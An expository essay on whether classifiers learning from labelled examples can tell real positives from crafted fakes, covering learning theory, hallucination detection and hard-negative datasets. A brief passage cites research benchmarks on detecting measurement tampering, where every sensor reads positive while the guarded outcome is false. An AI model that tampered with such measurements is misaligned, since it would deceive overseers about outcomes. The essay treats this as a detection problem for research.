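# Whether a classifier trained on labelled examples can tell real positives from adversarially crafted fakes

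## What a classifier learns from labelled examples

Supervised classification is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a sorting rule from examples that people have labelled by category. Spam filters, detectors of explicit images and systems that look for disease in lung scans all use it. The learned rule, called a classifier, judges whether an input belongs to some category. Classifiers are often right about nearly all the inputs they ordinarily receive, but they can also accept an item built to resemble a member of the category, such as a forged banknote or an email that copies a bank's layout. Whether more labelled examples would fix this depends first on what labelled examples achieve in the ordinary case.

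*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, begins with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has to learn which papayas at the market are tasty. The newcomer chooses two features, colour and softness, then examines some papayas and tastes each one. Each papaya is an input, its taste is the label, and these pairs form the training data. Tasty papayas are the positives, or members of the category, and the others are negatives. The formal model also assumes that papayas are drawn at random from a fixed source, the training distribution, which the newcomer can learn about only from the sample. A classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya from the same source.

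Training searches for a rule that fits the examples, but a rule can fit them perfectly and still do badly on new cases, which is called overfitting. For example, a rule could list every papaya the newcomer has tasted, repeat the recorded label for each, and call everything else not tasty. It makes no mistakes on the training data, but if half of all papayas are tasty and no two are exactly alike, it is wrong about half of the new ones. The usual remedy is to search only within a limited set of candidate rules fixed in advance, called the hypothesis class. The newcomer might consider only rules that draw a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness and call everything inside it tasty. Such a restriction is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the examples. Whoever sets up the learning has to supply this bias, because the examples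 do not.

Because a classifier can memorise its training examples, practitioners test it on held-out examples, which they kept out of training. If it mislabels 10 of 1,000 held-out papayas, its error rate on papayas from the same source is probably near 1%.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the simplest summary of such a test. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the classifier accepts. Most classifiers compute a score and accept whatever scores above a threshold, so a stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but also rejects some members. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. *Classification*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, explains that AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

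### How many examples are enough

For a finite hypothesis class there is a clean answer, which goes back to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1984. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives it with a short proof. Suppose the class H contains |H| rules and one of them is exactly right. Choose an error ε that would be tolerable, and a probability δ of drawing an unlucky sample. Then take

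m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

independent random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H that fits all m of them has error at most ε.

This is because a bad rule, one with error above ε, classifies a random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula.

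Suppose H contains 2^20 rules, about a million, each specified by twenty yes-or-no choices, and that ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The number of examples needed is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε = (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or about 1,690. A given bad rule has a chance of roughly 4 in 100 million of fitting all of them, so the chance that any of a million bad rules does so is less than 5%.

This takes surprisingly few examples. Each further yes-or-no choice doubles the class but requires only about 69 more examples. Cutting the risk of an unlucky sample from 5% to one in a million brings the total to about 2,770. But reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many examples.

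A modern neural network can have billions of parameters, so it can represent far more than a million rules. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a variant of the same bound still covers such networks. This variant assigns each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with larger weights for simpler rules and a total of at most 1. It then replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)) for the rule that training picked. A network that compresses into a small file counts as simple however many parameters it has. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it excludes no rule outright.

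Wilson's version also does not assume that some rule is exactly right, so it requires more examples. With equal weights on 2^20 rules and the same ε and δ, it takes about 84,300 examples to ensure that the true error exceeds the training error by no more than one percentage point.

All of these bounds assume that future inputs come from the training distribution. Aaronson calls this the "most serious drawback" of the basic theorem and compares the learner to an undergraduate who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems. The proof relies on this assumption from the start, because ε is a probability under that distribution. For a classifier with 1% error, the theorem limits how often the training distribution produces inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It does not identify those inputs or give any reason to think that an adversary searching for them would fail.

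### Fake items and false verdicts

Suppose a trader at the papaya market dyes and softens unripe fruit. The doctored fruit are fake positives, or fakes, meaning items that show the usual signs of membership but are not members. A real positive shows the same signs and is a member. A doctored papaya is a fake even before anyone judges it, but a false positive occurs only when a classifier accepts a non-member. That non-member could be a careful fake or a plainly green papaya that a classifier with a poor rule accepts.

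| Item | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real positive | correct | false negative |
| Fake positive | false positive | correct |
| Ordinary non-member | false positive | correct |

The terms "real positive" and "fake positive" come from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In its datasets, several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. In a fake positive, every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. The paper avoids "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe a model's predictions, while the difference between real and fake positives exists whether or not a model predicts anything.

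Rare fakes barely affect the usual measures of success. If 1 in 10,000 apparent positives is a fake, a classifier that accepts everything with the usual signs of a positive is 99.99% accurate on apparent positives, even though it catches no fakes. If an adversary then makes half of the apparent positives fakes, the same classifier's accuracy on them falls to 50%.

Google advises against using accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other, but changing the metric is not enough if the test set stays the same. If 10,000 ordinary non-members are added to the original 10,000 items and the classifier rejects them all, it has accepted one non-member out of 10,001, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.99995. On the fakes alone, the false positive rate is 100%, and the AUROC for real positives against fakes is 0.5, which is chance. For this reason,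 Roger and colleagues score their detectors only on pairs of one real positive and one fake.

The sample-size guarantee does not help much here either. A random sample of 1,690 apparent positives has about an 84% chance of containing no fakes. The rule "accept everything with the usual signs" has an error of 0.0001 on apparent positives, a hundredth of the 1% that the guarantee allows. To make sure that any rule fitting the data rejects at least nine fakes in ten, the error bound ε must be 0.00001. For the same class of a million rules, this requires about 1.7 million labelled examples, and the guarantee would still cover only the sort of fakes already in circulation.

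### Zebras and barns

Recognising a category and distinguishing its members from look-alikes are different abilities. A look-alike is any non-member that is very similar to members, whether it arose naturally or someone made it. Philosophers drew much the same distinction when they asked what it takes to know that a thing is what it appears to be.

Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, imagines a parent at the zoo who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and tells a child they are zebras. The parent would have the same evidence if the zoo had cleverly disguised some mules, so the evidence does not count against that possibility. Dretske concedes that the parent does not know that the animals are not disguised mules. More controversially, he maintains that the parent still knows they are zebras, because this knowledge requires telling zebras apart only from the relevant alternatives,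 and disguised mules are not normally among them.

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes a man named Henry who drives through the country, sees a barn and correctly calls it a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. His eyesight and evidence are as good as ever, yet most people hesitate to say he knows it is a barn, since he would have called a facade a barn too. Goldman explains that the nearby facades make a remote possibility relevant. He leaves open whether there is a correct list of relevant alternatives, but suggests that people take an alternative more seriously when it is more likely or closer to the actual situation.

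The negatives in a classifier's training data serve as the relevant alternatives. If a classifier is trained on zebras against lions and giraffes, the rule "striped and shaped like a horse" separates them perfectly. A classifier that learns this rule recognises zebras but cannot tell them from disguised mules, because no training example required it to. Whether that matters depends on how likely it is to encounter disguised mules in use.

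Goldman's test for knowledge can be applied to a classifier without deciding whether a classifier can "know" anything. The test is whether the verdict would have been the same if a look-alike had been in the same place. In his example, Sam sees Judy on the street and recognizes her as Judy. If he would have said the same of her identical twin Trudy, he does not know that it is Judy. If he reliably tells the twins apart, he may know it, even if he has no idea which cue he uses. A classifier may also depend on a cue that nobody can name, so inspecting it is a poor substitute for testing it on look-alikes. The same look-alikes can also be used as training examples with correct labels, in which case they are called hard negatives.

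### What an adversary changes

An adversary can change which inputs occur. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes spammers who get explicit images past automatic filters with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle laid over the picture. If the training distribution never produced such images, a classifier can have a low error on that distribution however it labels them. This can also happen without an adversary. A system that learned from lung scans made before 2019 may miss the abnormalities of COVID-19 because its training data contained none.

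An adversary can also control how often each input appears. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone who finds a single input that a classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly. They demonstrated this on handwritten letters by finding test examples that a trained classifier misread and repeating them many times in the test set. Suppose a classifier errs on one input in a million. If an adversary finds that input and makes it half of the traffic, the error rate is at least 50%, even though the earlier estimate of one in a million was accurate for the original traffic.

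A classifier may also accept a fake because it closely resembles real positives. Suppose that tasty papayas score between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale of softness, and that the untasty ones at the market are all hard and score below 3. Every cut-off between 3 and 6 fits the examples and makes no errors on ordinary fruit. These cut-offs disagree only about papayas that the market never sold. A trader who softens unripe fruit to 5 gets it past any classifier with a lower cut-off, and nothing in the training data ruled out such a cut-off. Some attacks start even closer, with an ordinary input that the attacker changes too slightly for a person to notice. If the trader achieves a softness of 7 and the right colour as well, no rule that uses only colour and softness can reject the fake without also rejecting good fruit, so telling them apart would require tasting them.

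## What positive and negative examples can settle in principle

The sample-size guarantees allow a small error, and a rare fake can fall within it. In 1967, partly to study how children learn to speak, E. Mark Gold built a stricter model that allows no error but gives the learner endless examples and unlimited time. What the learner can work out in this model depends heavily on whether the examples include negatives.

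A language in Gold's model is a set of strings, and the learner has to work out which set it is. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that the central argument depends only on how the possible sets relate to one another, so the items could be banknotes and the set could be the genuine ones. The learner starts with a collection of candidate sets that includes the right one, just as a classifier starts with a hypothesis class. Examples then arrive one at a time, forever, and after each one the learner names a candidate.

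*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes the two kinds of stream that Gold considered. A positive stream, which Gold called a text, contains every member of the target set at least once and nothing else, in any order and with any repetitions. A labelled stream, which he called an informant, contains every possible item with its correct label.

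The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always outputs the same correct candidate. To identify a whole collection, a single learner must do this for every candidate and every permissible stream. The learner need not detect when it has reached its final guess, and Lange and colleagues note that whether it has done so is in general undecidable.

A learner can identify any countable collection from labelled streams. A collection is countable if its candidates fit on a single list, even an infinite one. The learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the target disagrees with it about some item, and the stream eventually includes that item with its label. Only finitely many candidates are ahead of the target, so the learner eventually rules them all out. This argument ignores computability,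 but Gold required learners to be computer programs. Johnson notes that no program can identify the class of all computable languages, even with labels, though one can identify the very broad subclass of primitive recursive languages.

The same method fails on positive streams because a genuine item can show that a candidate is too small but never that it is too large. Gold proved that no learner can identify, from positive streams, a collection that contains every finite set and at least one infinite set. This rules out some ordinary collections, such as the regular languages, the sets of strings that the simplest pattern-matching programs recognise.

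### Tell-tales

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which collections a learner can identify from positive streams. Her condition is that every set L in the collection has a finite subset T for which no set L′ in the collection satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

Such a T is called a tell-tale for L: a finite set of members of L that no smaller candidate inside L contains in full. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risking that the truth is one of those smaller candidates. The truth might still be a larger candidate, but then the learner will eventually see an item outside L and can correct its guess. According to *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), this condition makes it possible to avoid over-generalising without negative examples.

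To use tell-tales, the learner outputs the first candidate on its list that contains every item so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. If a wrong candidate ahead of the target lacks some member of the target, that member eventually arrives and eliminates it. If the wrong candidate is strictly larger than the target, its tell-tale can't lie wholly inside the target, because the target would then be a smaller candidate containing that tell-tale. The tell-tale therefore never appears in full, and the learner never outputs that candidate.

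The condition is also necessary. If a learner identifies L from every positive stream, there must be some finite run of members of L after which it guesses L and no further members of L change that guess. Otherwise an adversary could build a stream that includes every member of L but makes the learner change its guess forever. The items in that run form a tell-tale, because if a smaller candidate contained them all, a stream for that candidate could start with the same run, and the learner would wrongly stay on L.

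If the learner has to be a program, it also needs some way to obtain the tell-tales, since their existence is not enough, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) stresses. According to Lange and colleagues, a procedure that lists the elements of each tell-tale suffices, even if it never signals that the list is complete.

In the collection whose candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, the number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i. Any candidate that contains i consists of the multiples of some divisor of i, so it includes all the multiples of i and cannot be smaller. A learner can therefore identify the correct candidate in this collection from positive examples alone.

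### One fake banknote, or none

Suppose banknotes carry the serial numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and a learner must work out whether all of them are genuine or all but one. The candidates are "all genuine" and, for each number s, "all but s". Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, point out that "all genuine" has no tell-tale. Any finite set of notes leaves out some number s, so "all but s" contains the whole set and is strictly contained in "all genuine". By Angluin's theorem, no learner can always identify the right candidate from genuine notes alone.

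To make a given learner fail, an adversary starts by withholding note 1 and showing notes 2, 3, 4 and so on. If note 1 were the fake, this would be a complete stream of the genuine notes, so a successful learner must at some point name 1 as the fake. When it does, the adversary shows note 1, withholds the lowest number not yet shown, and carries on with the others until the learner names that one. If this goes on forever, every number eventually appears, so all the notes are genuine, but the learner keeps naming new fakes and never settles on an answer. If the learner instead never names some withheld note, the adversary never shows it, so that note is the fake and the learner has missed it. Johnson proves Gold's theorem with the same strategy, applied to an infinite chain of ever larger sets.

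The difficulty arises because there may be no fake. If the learner knew that exactly one note was fake, it could identify that note from genuine notes alone. It could always guess the lowest number it had not yet seen, and once every number below the fake's number, s, had appeared, its guess would stay at s. Lange and colleagues give an equivalent class as an example of one identifiable from positive examples.

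*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) generalises Angluin's condition to learners that give a list of k guesses at each step. For the banknotes, two guesses are enough: "all genuine" and "all but the lowest number not yet seen". From some point on, one of them is right. But someone checking banknotes would want to know whether there is a fake, and the list never settles that.

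Labels on every note settle whether there is a fake and which note it is. The learner answers "all genuine" until a note labelled "fake" arrives, and from then on it names that note. It is right from the start if there is no fake, and right as soon as s arrives if note s is fake. Until then, the labels can't distinguish the two cases. If s is 1,000,001 and the notes come in order, the first million labels are all "genuine", just as they would be if there were no fake.

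In this collection, the only negative example that could help is the fake itself. This remains true if any finite number of fakes is allowed, because a label on one fake gives no information about the other notes.

A collection with more structure behaves differently. Suppose that the mint stopped at some unknown number n and forgers made every higher note, or else that the mint never stopped and every note is genuine. Genuine notes alone still can't settle which is true, because any finite set of them is consistent with both possibilities. But if an examiner finds that note 501 is a fake, then so is every note above it, which leaves at most 500 possible values of n. Genuine notes can then identify n, because it is the highest number that ever appears among them. Any other fake would also have left a finite number of possibilities.

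This advantage depends on the assumption that forgers only use numbers above n. If someone forges note 37 when n is 400, the true set is not among the candidates and the theorems do not apply. The labels seen so far cannot show that an adversary is unable to break the pattern, so the learner needs some other reason to believe this.

### Detecting false statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply Gold's model to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. K is the set of true statements, which is one of a countable collection of candidates, and G is the set of statements that the language model can produce. A detector receives a stream of true statements and can check whether any given statement belongs to G. It must eventually settle on the right answer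 to whether everything in G is true. The detector therefore judges the language model as a whole, which is a weaker requirement than judging each output.

Even so, Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a collection exactly when a learner can identify the collection from streams of positive examples. This is plausible in the banknote example. If G is a printing press that can print every serial number, deciding whether it ever prints a fake means deciding whether any serial number is fake.

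A detector can use an identifier by running it on the true statements and treating its current guess as the truth. At step t, the detector checks the first t statements on a fixed list of all possible statements, and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed set. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector raises no more false alarms. If G contains a falsehood, the detector eventually reaches it on the list and from then on reports a hallucination at every step.

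The other direction is harder because the detector only gives yes-or-no answers about G. At step t, the procedure takes the candidates among the first t on the list that contain every true statement so far, and runs a copy of the detector on each, as if that candidate were a language model's output. It then names the first candidate that the detector clears. A candidate that lacks some true statement is ruled out once that statement appears in the stream. A candidate strictly larger than K contains a falsehood, so the detector eventually flags it. K passes both tests from some point on, and only finitely many candidates come before it, so the procedure eventually settles on K.

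So detection from true statements alone is possible when the collection satisfies Angluin's condition. Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their model with an example where it is possible, the multiples of an unknown number. They regard the overall result as negative because few collections satisfy the condition. This is fair for broad collections such as the regular languages, but there are useful exceptions. Lange and colleagues report that a learner can identify any collection in which each item belongs to only finitely many candidates, as well as Angluin's "pattern languages", the sets of strings that match a template with variables. Applying the negative result to real language models requires assuming that the possible sets of true statements are more like the broad collections than these exceptions.

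Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every countable collection when statements are labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination if a statement labelled false is in G. If G contains a falsehood, the stream of labelled statements will eventually include it. Karbasi and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for training language models with human feedback, and they call explicit negative examples fundamentally necessary.

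That infers a lot from a short proof. The proof's detector compares the language model's outputs with a growing list of known falsehoods and never uses the collection of candidates, so it doesn't generalise from one falsehood to another. "Necessary" also seems too strong, because when a collection has no tell-tales, the detector needs something besides true statements, but this need not be a set of labelled falsehoods. Li and colleagues mention 2026 work by Peng and others that gets around Gold's negative results by showing the learner traces of the computation that accepts each string. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negatives a detector needs and whether detection still works when some of them are mislabelled. They also suggest an easier task, detecting only whether the density of falsehoods exceeds some threshold.

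### Pairs in which nobody marks the fake

Sometimes a person knows that exactly one of two items belongs to a category but cannot tell, or does not want to disclose, which one. Li and colleagues study a stream of such unordered pairs. The two items need not be similar, although "contrast pair" usually means two nearly identical inputs with different correct labels. Every member of the category must appear in some pair, but some non-members may never appear.

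When the data are clean, hiding the order within each pair can remove information the learner needs. Suppose that either the odd-numbered notes are genuine and the even-numbered ones fake, or the reverse. A learner shown a single genuine note can tell which case holds. But the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on each contain one genuine note and one fake in both cases, so a learner that sees only these pairs can never tell.

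Li and colleagues prove that this is typical for countable collections in which every candidate contains some items but not all. Whenever a learner can identify such a collection from clean pairs, it can also do so from a positive stream, but the converse fails. Identification from pairs requires Angluin's condition and also requires that any two candidates, if neither contains the other, share at least one item and together cover all the items. The odd and even notes fail this second condition because they have no items in common.

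When some of the data are wrong, pairs can do better than positives. In the earlier case of exactly one fake, s, a positive stream with a single wrong entry can list every number, including s. This stream is the same whatever s is, so no learner can identify s from it. But every correct pair contains s, because s is the only fake. The learner can therefore count how many pairs leave out each number and name the number with the lowest count.

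In an example from the paper, where the numbering starts at 0, the fake is 3 and the pairs are {3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. The third pair is wrong, and it is the only one missing 3. The numbers 0 and 4 are each missing from four pairs, and 1, 2 and 5 are each missing from five. As more pairs arrive, the count of pairs missing 3 never exceeds the number of wrong pairs, while every other number's count grows without limit. The method works for any finite number of wrong pairs, and the learner doesn't need to know that number.

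Pairs help because every correct pair includes a fake, which a clean positive stream never does, but the benefit depends on the collection. A learner can tolerate k wrong pairs only if any two candidates, neither of which contains the other, share at least 2k + 1 items. This is because an adversary can arrange up to 2k revealing pairs so that k of them look like errors under one candidate and k under the other. Any two candidates in the one-fake collection share infinitely many notes, so they meet this condition for every k. For other collections, a learner can tolerate k wrong entries in a positive stream but not k wrong pairs.

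If wrong pairs keep appearing forever, no learner can tell any two candidates apart on every such stream, however rare the wrong pairs are. Any two candidates share some pair that is correct under both, so an adversary can repeat that pair almost all the time and, less and less often, insert the pairs that make the stream complete for each candidate. This works even if the number of wrong pairs among the first n grows only like log log n, which is about three in the first billion.

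Slow but endless contamination of the training data can therefore defeat the learner in principle. However, the adversary in this proof relies on showing the learner almost nothing new. In the one-fake collection, the learner still succeeds if the number of different genuine notes it has seen in correct pairs eventually stays more than one ahead of the number of wrong pairs.

### Producing genuine items is easier than recognising fakes

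In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the target set to producing new members of it. The learner sees a stream of positive examples and, from some point on, must produce only members that have not yet appeared. Karbasi and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved this is possible for every countable collection of infinite sets, including the many collections that no learner can identify.

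In the banknote example, generating genuine numbers is easy. At step n, the generator outputs some number above n that it has not yet seen. If there is a fake s, every output from step s onwards is above s and therefore genuine. The generator succeeds without ever learning whether a fake exists, because it can choose numbers that are safe either way, whereas a detector has to judge any number it is given, including s. So in this model, being able to generate genuine items endlessly does not imply being able to recognise a fake.

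The gap narrows if the generator also has to cover much of the target set. Karbasi and colleagues cite several results showing that this requirement, known as breadth, makes generation harder, and in some cases as hard as identification. Generation can also fail when the learner sees only unordered pairs. In the example of the odd and even notes, no number is genuine in both cases, so the generator has no safe choice.

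### What the idealisations change

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, since a real detector has less time and computing power than theirs and its data contain errors. Those simplifications do make the learner's task easier, but the model also makes it harder than it usually is in practice by requiring the learner to succeed on every ordering of the examples, including orderings that an adversary designs to mislead it. This is why Johnson argues that Gold's theorem reveals little about how children learn languages. He compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but causes no trouble for actual calculators.

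In Gold's model, the absence of note 6 from the genuine notes seen so far doesn't show that it is fake, because a genuine note can appear arbitrarily late in the stream. Johnson argues that a learner that treats absence as evidence is still a learner, so Gold's theorem applies to it too. But if the notes were independent random draws and the learner knew how likely each genuine note was to appear, a long enough absence would be strong evidence, and the learner could settle the banknote question with probability 1. The learner needs some knowledge of the probabilities as well as random draws, since Karbasi and colleagues say that their results carry over to randomly generated data.

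Gold's standard of success is also extreme, since one wrong note out of infinitely many counts as failure. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, replaces exact agreement with closeness under any chosen measure of distance between languages, and proves a necessary condition for learning in this broader sense, with Gold's theorem as a special case. How much the relaxation helps depends on the measure. If a single wrong note adds very little to the distance, "all genuine" is nearly right in every version of the one-fake problem, and the learner can give that answer without seeing any notes. But a shop that relied on this answer would accept the one fake note every time it received it.

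Shafer's Berkeley lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), present the limitations of Gold's definition as motivation for Valiant's later model, the source of the sample-size guarantees. Unlike Valiant's model, Gold's does not require the learner to succeed within a fixed number of examples. Johnson shows that such a deadline would make almost all learning impossible. If a learner must be right after n examples, an adversary can choose n examples that fit two candidates and only then decide which candidate is the target. Another approach is to let a classifier decline to judge unfamiliar inputs.

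The positive results for labelled streams depend most on full coverage. There are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so no labelled dataset could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. The exact fake a detector faces will almost never have been labelled. A classifier trained on a few million images therefore has to generalise from each negative to unlabelled images, as the learner did from note 501. Whether it does so correctly depends on its inductive bias and on which negatives it was given.

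## Look-alike negatives and the shortcuts they expose

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the category. For a classifier that has only seen zebras alongside lions and giraffes, "striped and shaped like a horse" is a shortcut. Easy negatives allow many shortcuts. If every non-member in the training data differs from the members in the same ten ways, any one of those differences fits the labels, and nothing in the data favours the one that defines the category. A non-member that differs only in the defining feature rules out the other nine.

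Studying the easy examples more closely does not solve this. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, notes that two accounts of how the data arose can imply the same training distribution but differ on which feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. The missing information has to come from other examples or outside knowledge. Hard negatives are the obvious examples to add, and researchers have measured their effect most clearly in paraphrase detection.

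### Flights from New York to Florida

A paraphrase detector judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Many detectors were trained on Quora Question Pairs, a set of about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, each labelled as a paraphrase or not. Most of the negatives are pairs of related questions. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on average, 51% of the distinct words in a paraphrase pair appear in both questions, compared with 34% in the other pairs, so word overlap is a useful shortcut.

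"Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but not the same as "Flights from Florida to New York", which has the same words. A paraphrase detector that counts shared words therefore gives the pair with different meanings the higher score. According to *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), the Quora data do little to correct this, because only about 1,000 of the pairs consist of the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

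Zhang, Baldridge and He therefore built PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset of sentence pairs with high word overlap. One program labelled the words of a real sentence by type, such as place name or adjective, and refilled the slots with the same words in a new order. It kept the result only if a language model scored it as nearly as natural as the original. For example, it turned "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" Most of these pairs were not paraphrases, so a second program made paraphrases by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which often changed the word order but kept the meaning. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed. The final dataset has 108,463 pairs.

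They then tested six models on the Quora part of PAWS. All six scored below 40% when trained only on ordinary Quora pairs. The table shows three of them, including BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, after ordinary training | PAWS, after adding PAWS pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BiLSTM, which reads words in sequence | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
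| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Only about 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT's 33.5% accuracy is close to the score from labelling every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs was 90.5% both before and after, so the ordinary test could not show whether a detector made much use of word order.

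The word-count model gained only one point from the same examples. It uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it cannot represent a good rule for the task. Hard negatives can rule out a bad rule, but they help only if the model can learn a better one.

Ordinary data contain some counterexamples to the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked for them by recording which Quora examples a simple model never learned, or learned and later got wrong again. They trained BERT on the full Quora data and then again on only these difficult examples. Its accuracy on PAWS rose from 34.5% to 48.8% without any PAWS training pairs, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by about two points. Its PAWS accuracy was still below the roughly 69% that a detector would score by never calling anything a paraphrase.

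Models carry over only part of what they learn from PAWS to other text. Zhang, Baldridge and He tested another model on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, where a perfect score is 100. The model scored 46.0 after training on ordinary Quora pairs, 70.5 with PAWS pairs from Quora added, and 92.9 with PAWS pairs from Wikipedia added instead.

### Telling similar objects apart

A larger experiment of this kind, *Same or Not?* (Marsili, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), used photographs. Its dataset, TWIN, contains 561,000 pairs of images for training models to judge whether two pictures show the same object. The positive pairs show a single object from different angles, in different light or against different backgrounds. The negative pairs show similar-looking objects, such as two vacuum cleaners of the same brand and colour with differently shaped dustbins. Software shortlisted objects for the negative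 pairs and people chose among them. An image generator supplied further variants with altered details.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model that handles images and text, and rewarded it only for a correct yes or no. They tested it on household objects it had not seen, retail products, birds, other animals and plants, artworks and landmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 67.0%. On animals and plants, which do not appear in TWIN, it rose from 54.4% to 73.7%. The gain on landmarks was only four points. An even smaller model, InternVL3.5, gained about three points on average and got slightly worse on animals and plants.

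To find out how much of this was due to the hard negatives, Marsili and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on 250,000 pairs and compared it with a version trained with random pairs in place of the hard negatives. Average accuracy was 53.0% before training, 58.6% with random negatives and 63.1% with hard ones, so more than half of the improvement came from simply practising the same-or-different task. On new household objects, though, random negatives raised accuracy only from 50.1% to 51.1%, while hard negatives raised it to 65.3%. On birds and landmarks, random negatives did slightly better than hard ones. Hard negatives helped most when the look-alikes in the test most resembled those in training.

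Much larger models did better without this training. GPT-4o averaged 86.1% across all the tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 82.2%. On pairs of household objects alone, where guessing would score 50%, they scored 92.2% and 89.1%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

### Contrast sets and rewordings

PAWS generates its look-alikes with programs, but people can also write them by hand. To make a contrast set, someone makes the smallest edit to an ordinary test item that changes its correct label. For example, a film review that ends "I stayed awake for all of it" might become one that ends "I stayed awake for none of it". A classifier that ignores the edited word gives both versions the same label, so it gets one wrong. Counterfactually edited data consist of such pairs, used for training. The two versions differ only in the edit, so only the edit can explain why their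 labels differ.

*PARAPHRASUS* (2024) reports that Llama and other large language models performed poorly on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

More recent studies test the opposite ability, giving the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models chose at least two different answers across paraphrases of the same question in 15% to 30% of cases. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), rewording changed whether the answer was correct for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. In many of these cases the model answered at least one version correctly, so it had the knowledge but did not apply it consistently.

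A classifier can therefore miss a small edit that changes the label, or change its prediction after one that doesn't. Training on hard negatives addresses the first problem but can make the second worse.

### When every edit changes the label

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, studied this in CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Its scores often don't reflect small changes to a caption. For a picture of brown grass, it gave "blue grass" a slightly higher score than "brown grass". Several research groups had tried to fix this by training CLIP further on captions they had made wrong by replacing or swapping words. On a test with replaced words, one of the resulting models, DAC-LLM, scored the correct caption higher 87.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the original CLIP.

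In that test, however, every altered caption was wrong. Kamath and colleagues added hard positives, which are captions with an equally small change that leaves them correct. "Chestnut grass" is one for brown grass, and "cutting board near pan" is one for "cutting board next to pan". These are the scores for the picture of grass:

| Caption | Original CLIP | CLIP trained on hard negatives | CLIP trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
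| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown grass (original caption) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass (wrong) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass (correct) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

After training on hard negatives, the model ranked "brown" above "blue" but ranked "chestnut" last. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every altered caption was wrong. The model could therefore fit the data by giving a low score to any caption that looked altered, whether or not the alteration changed the meaning.

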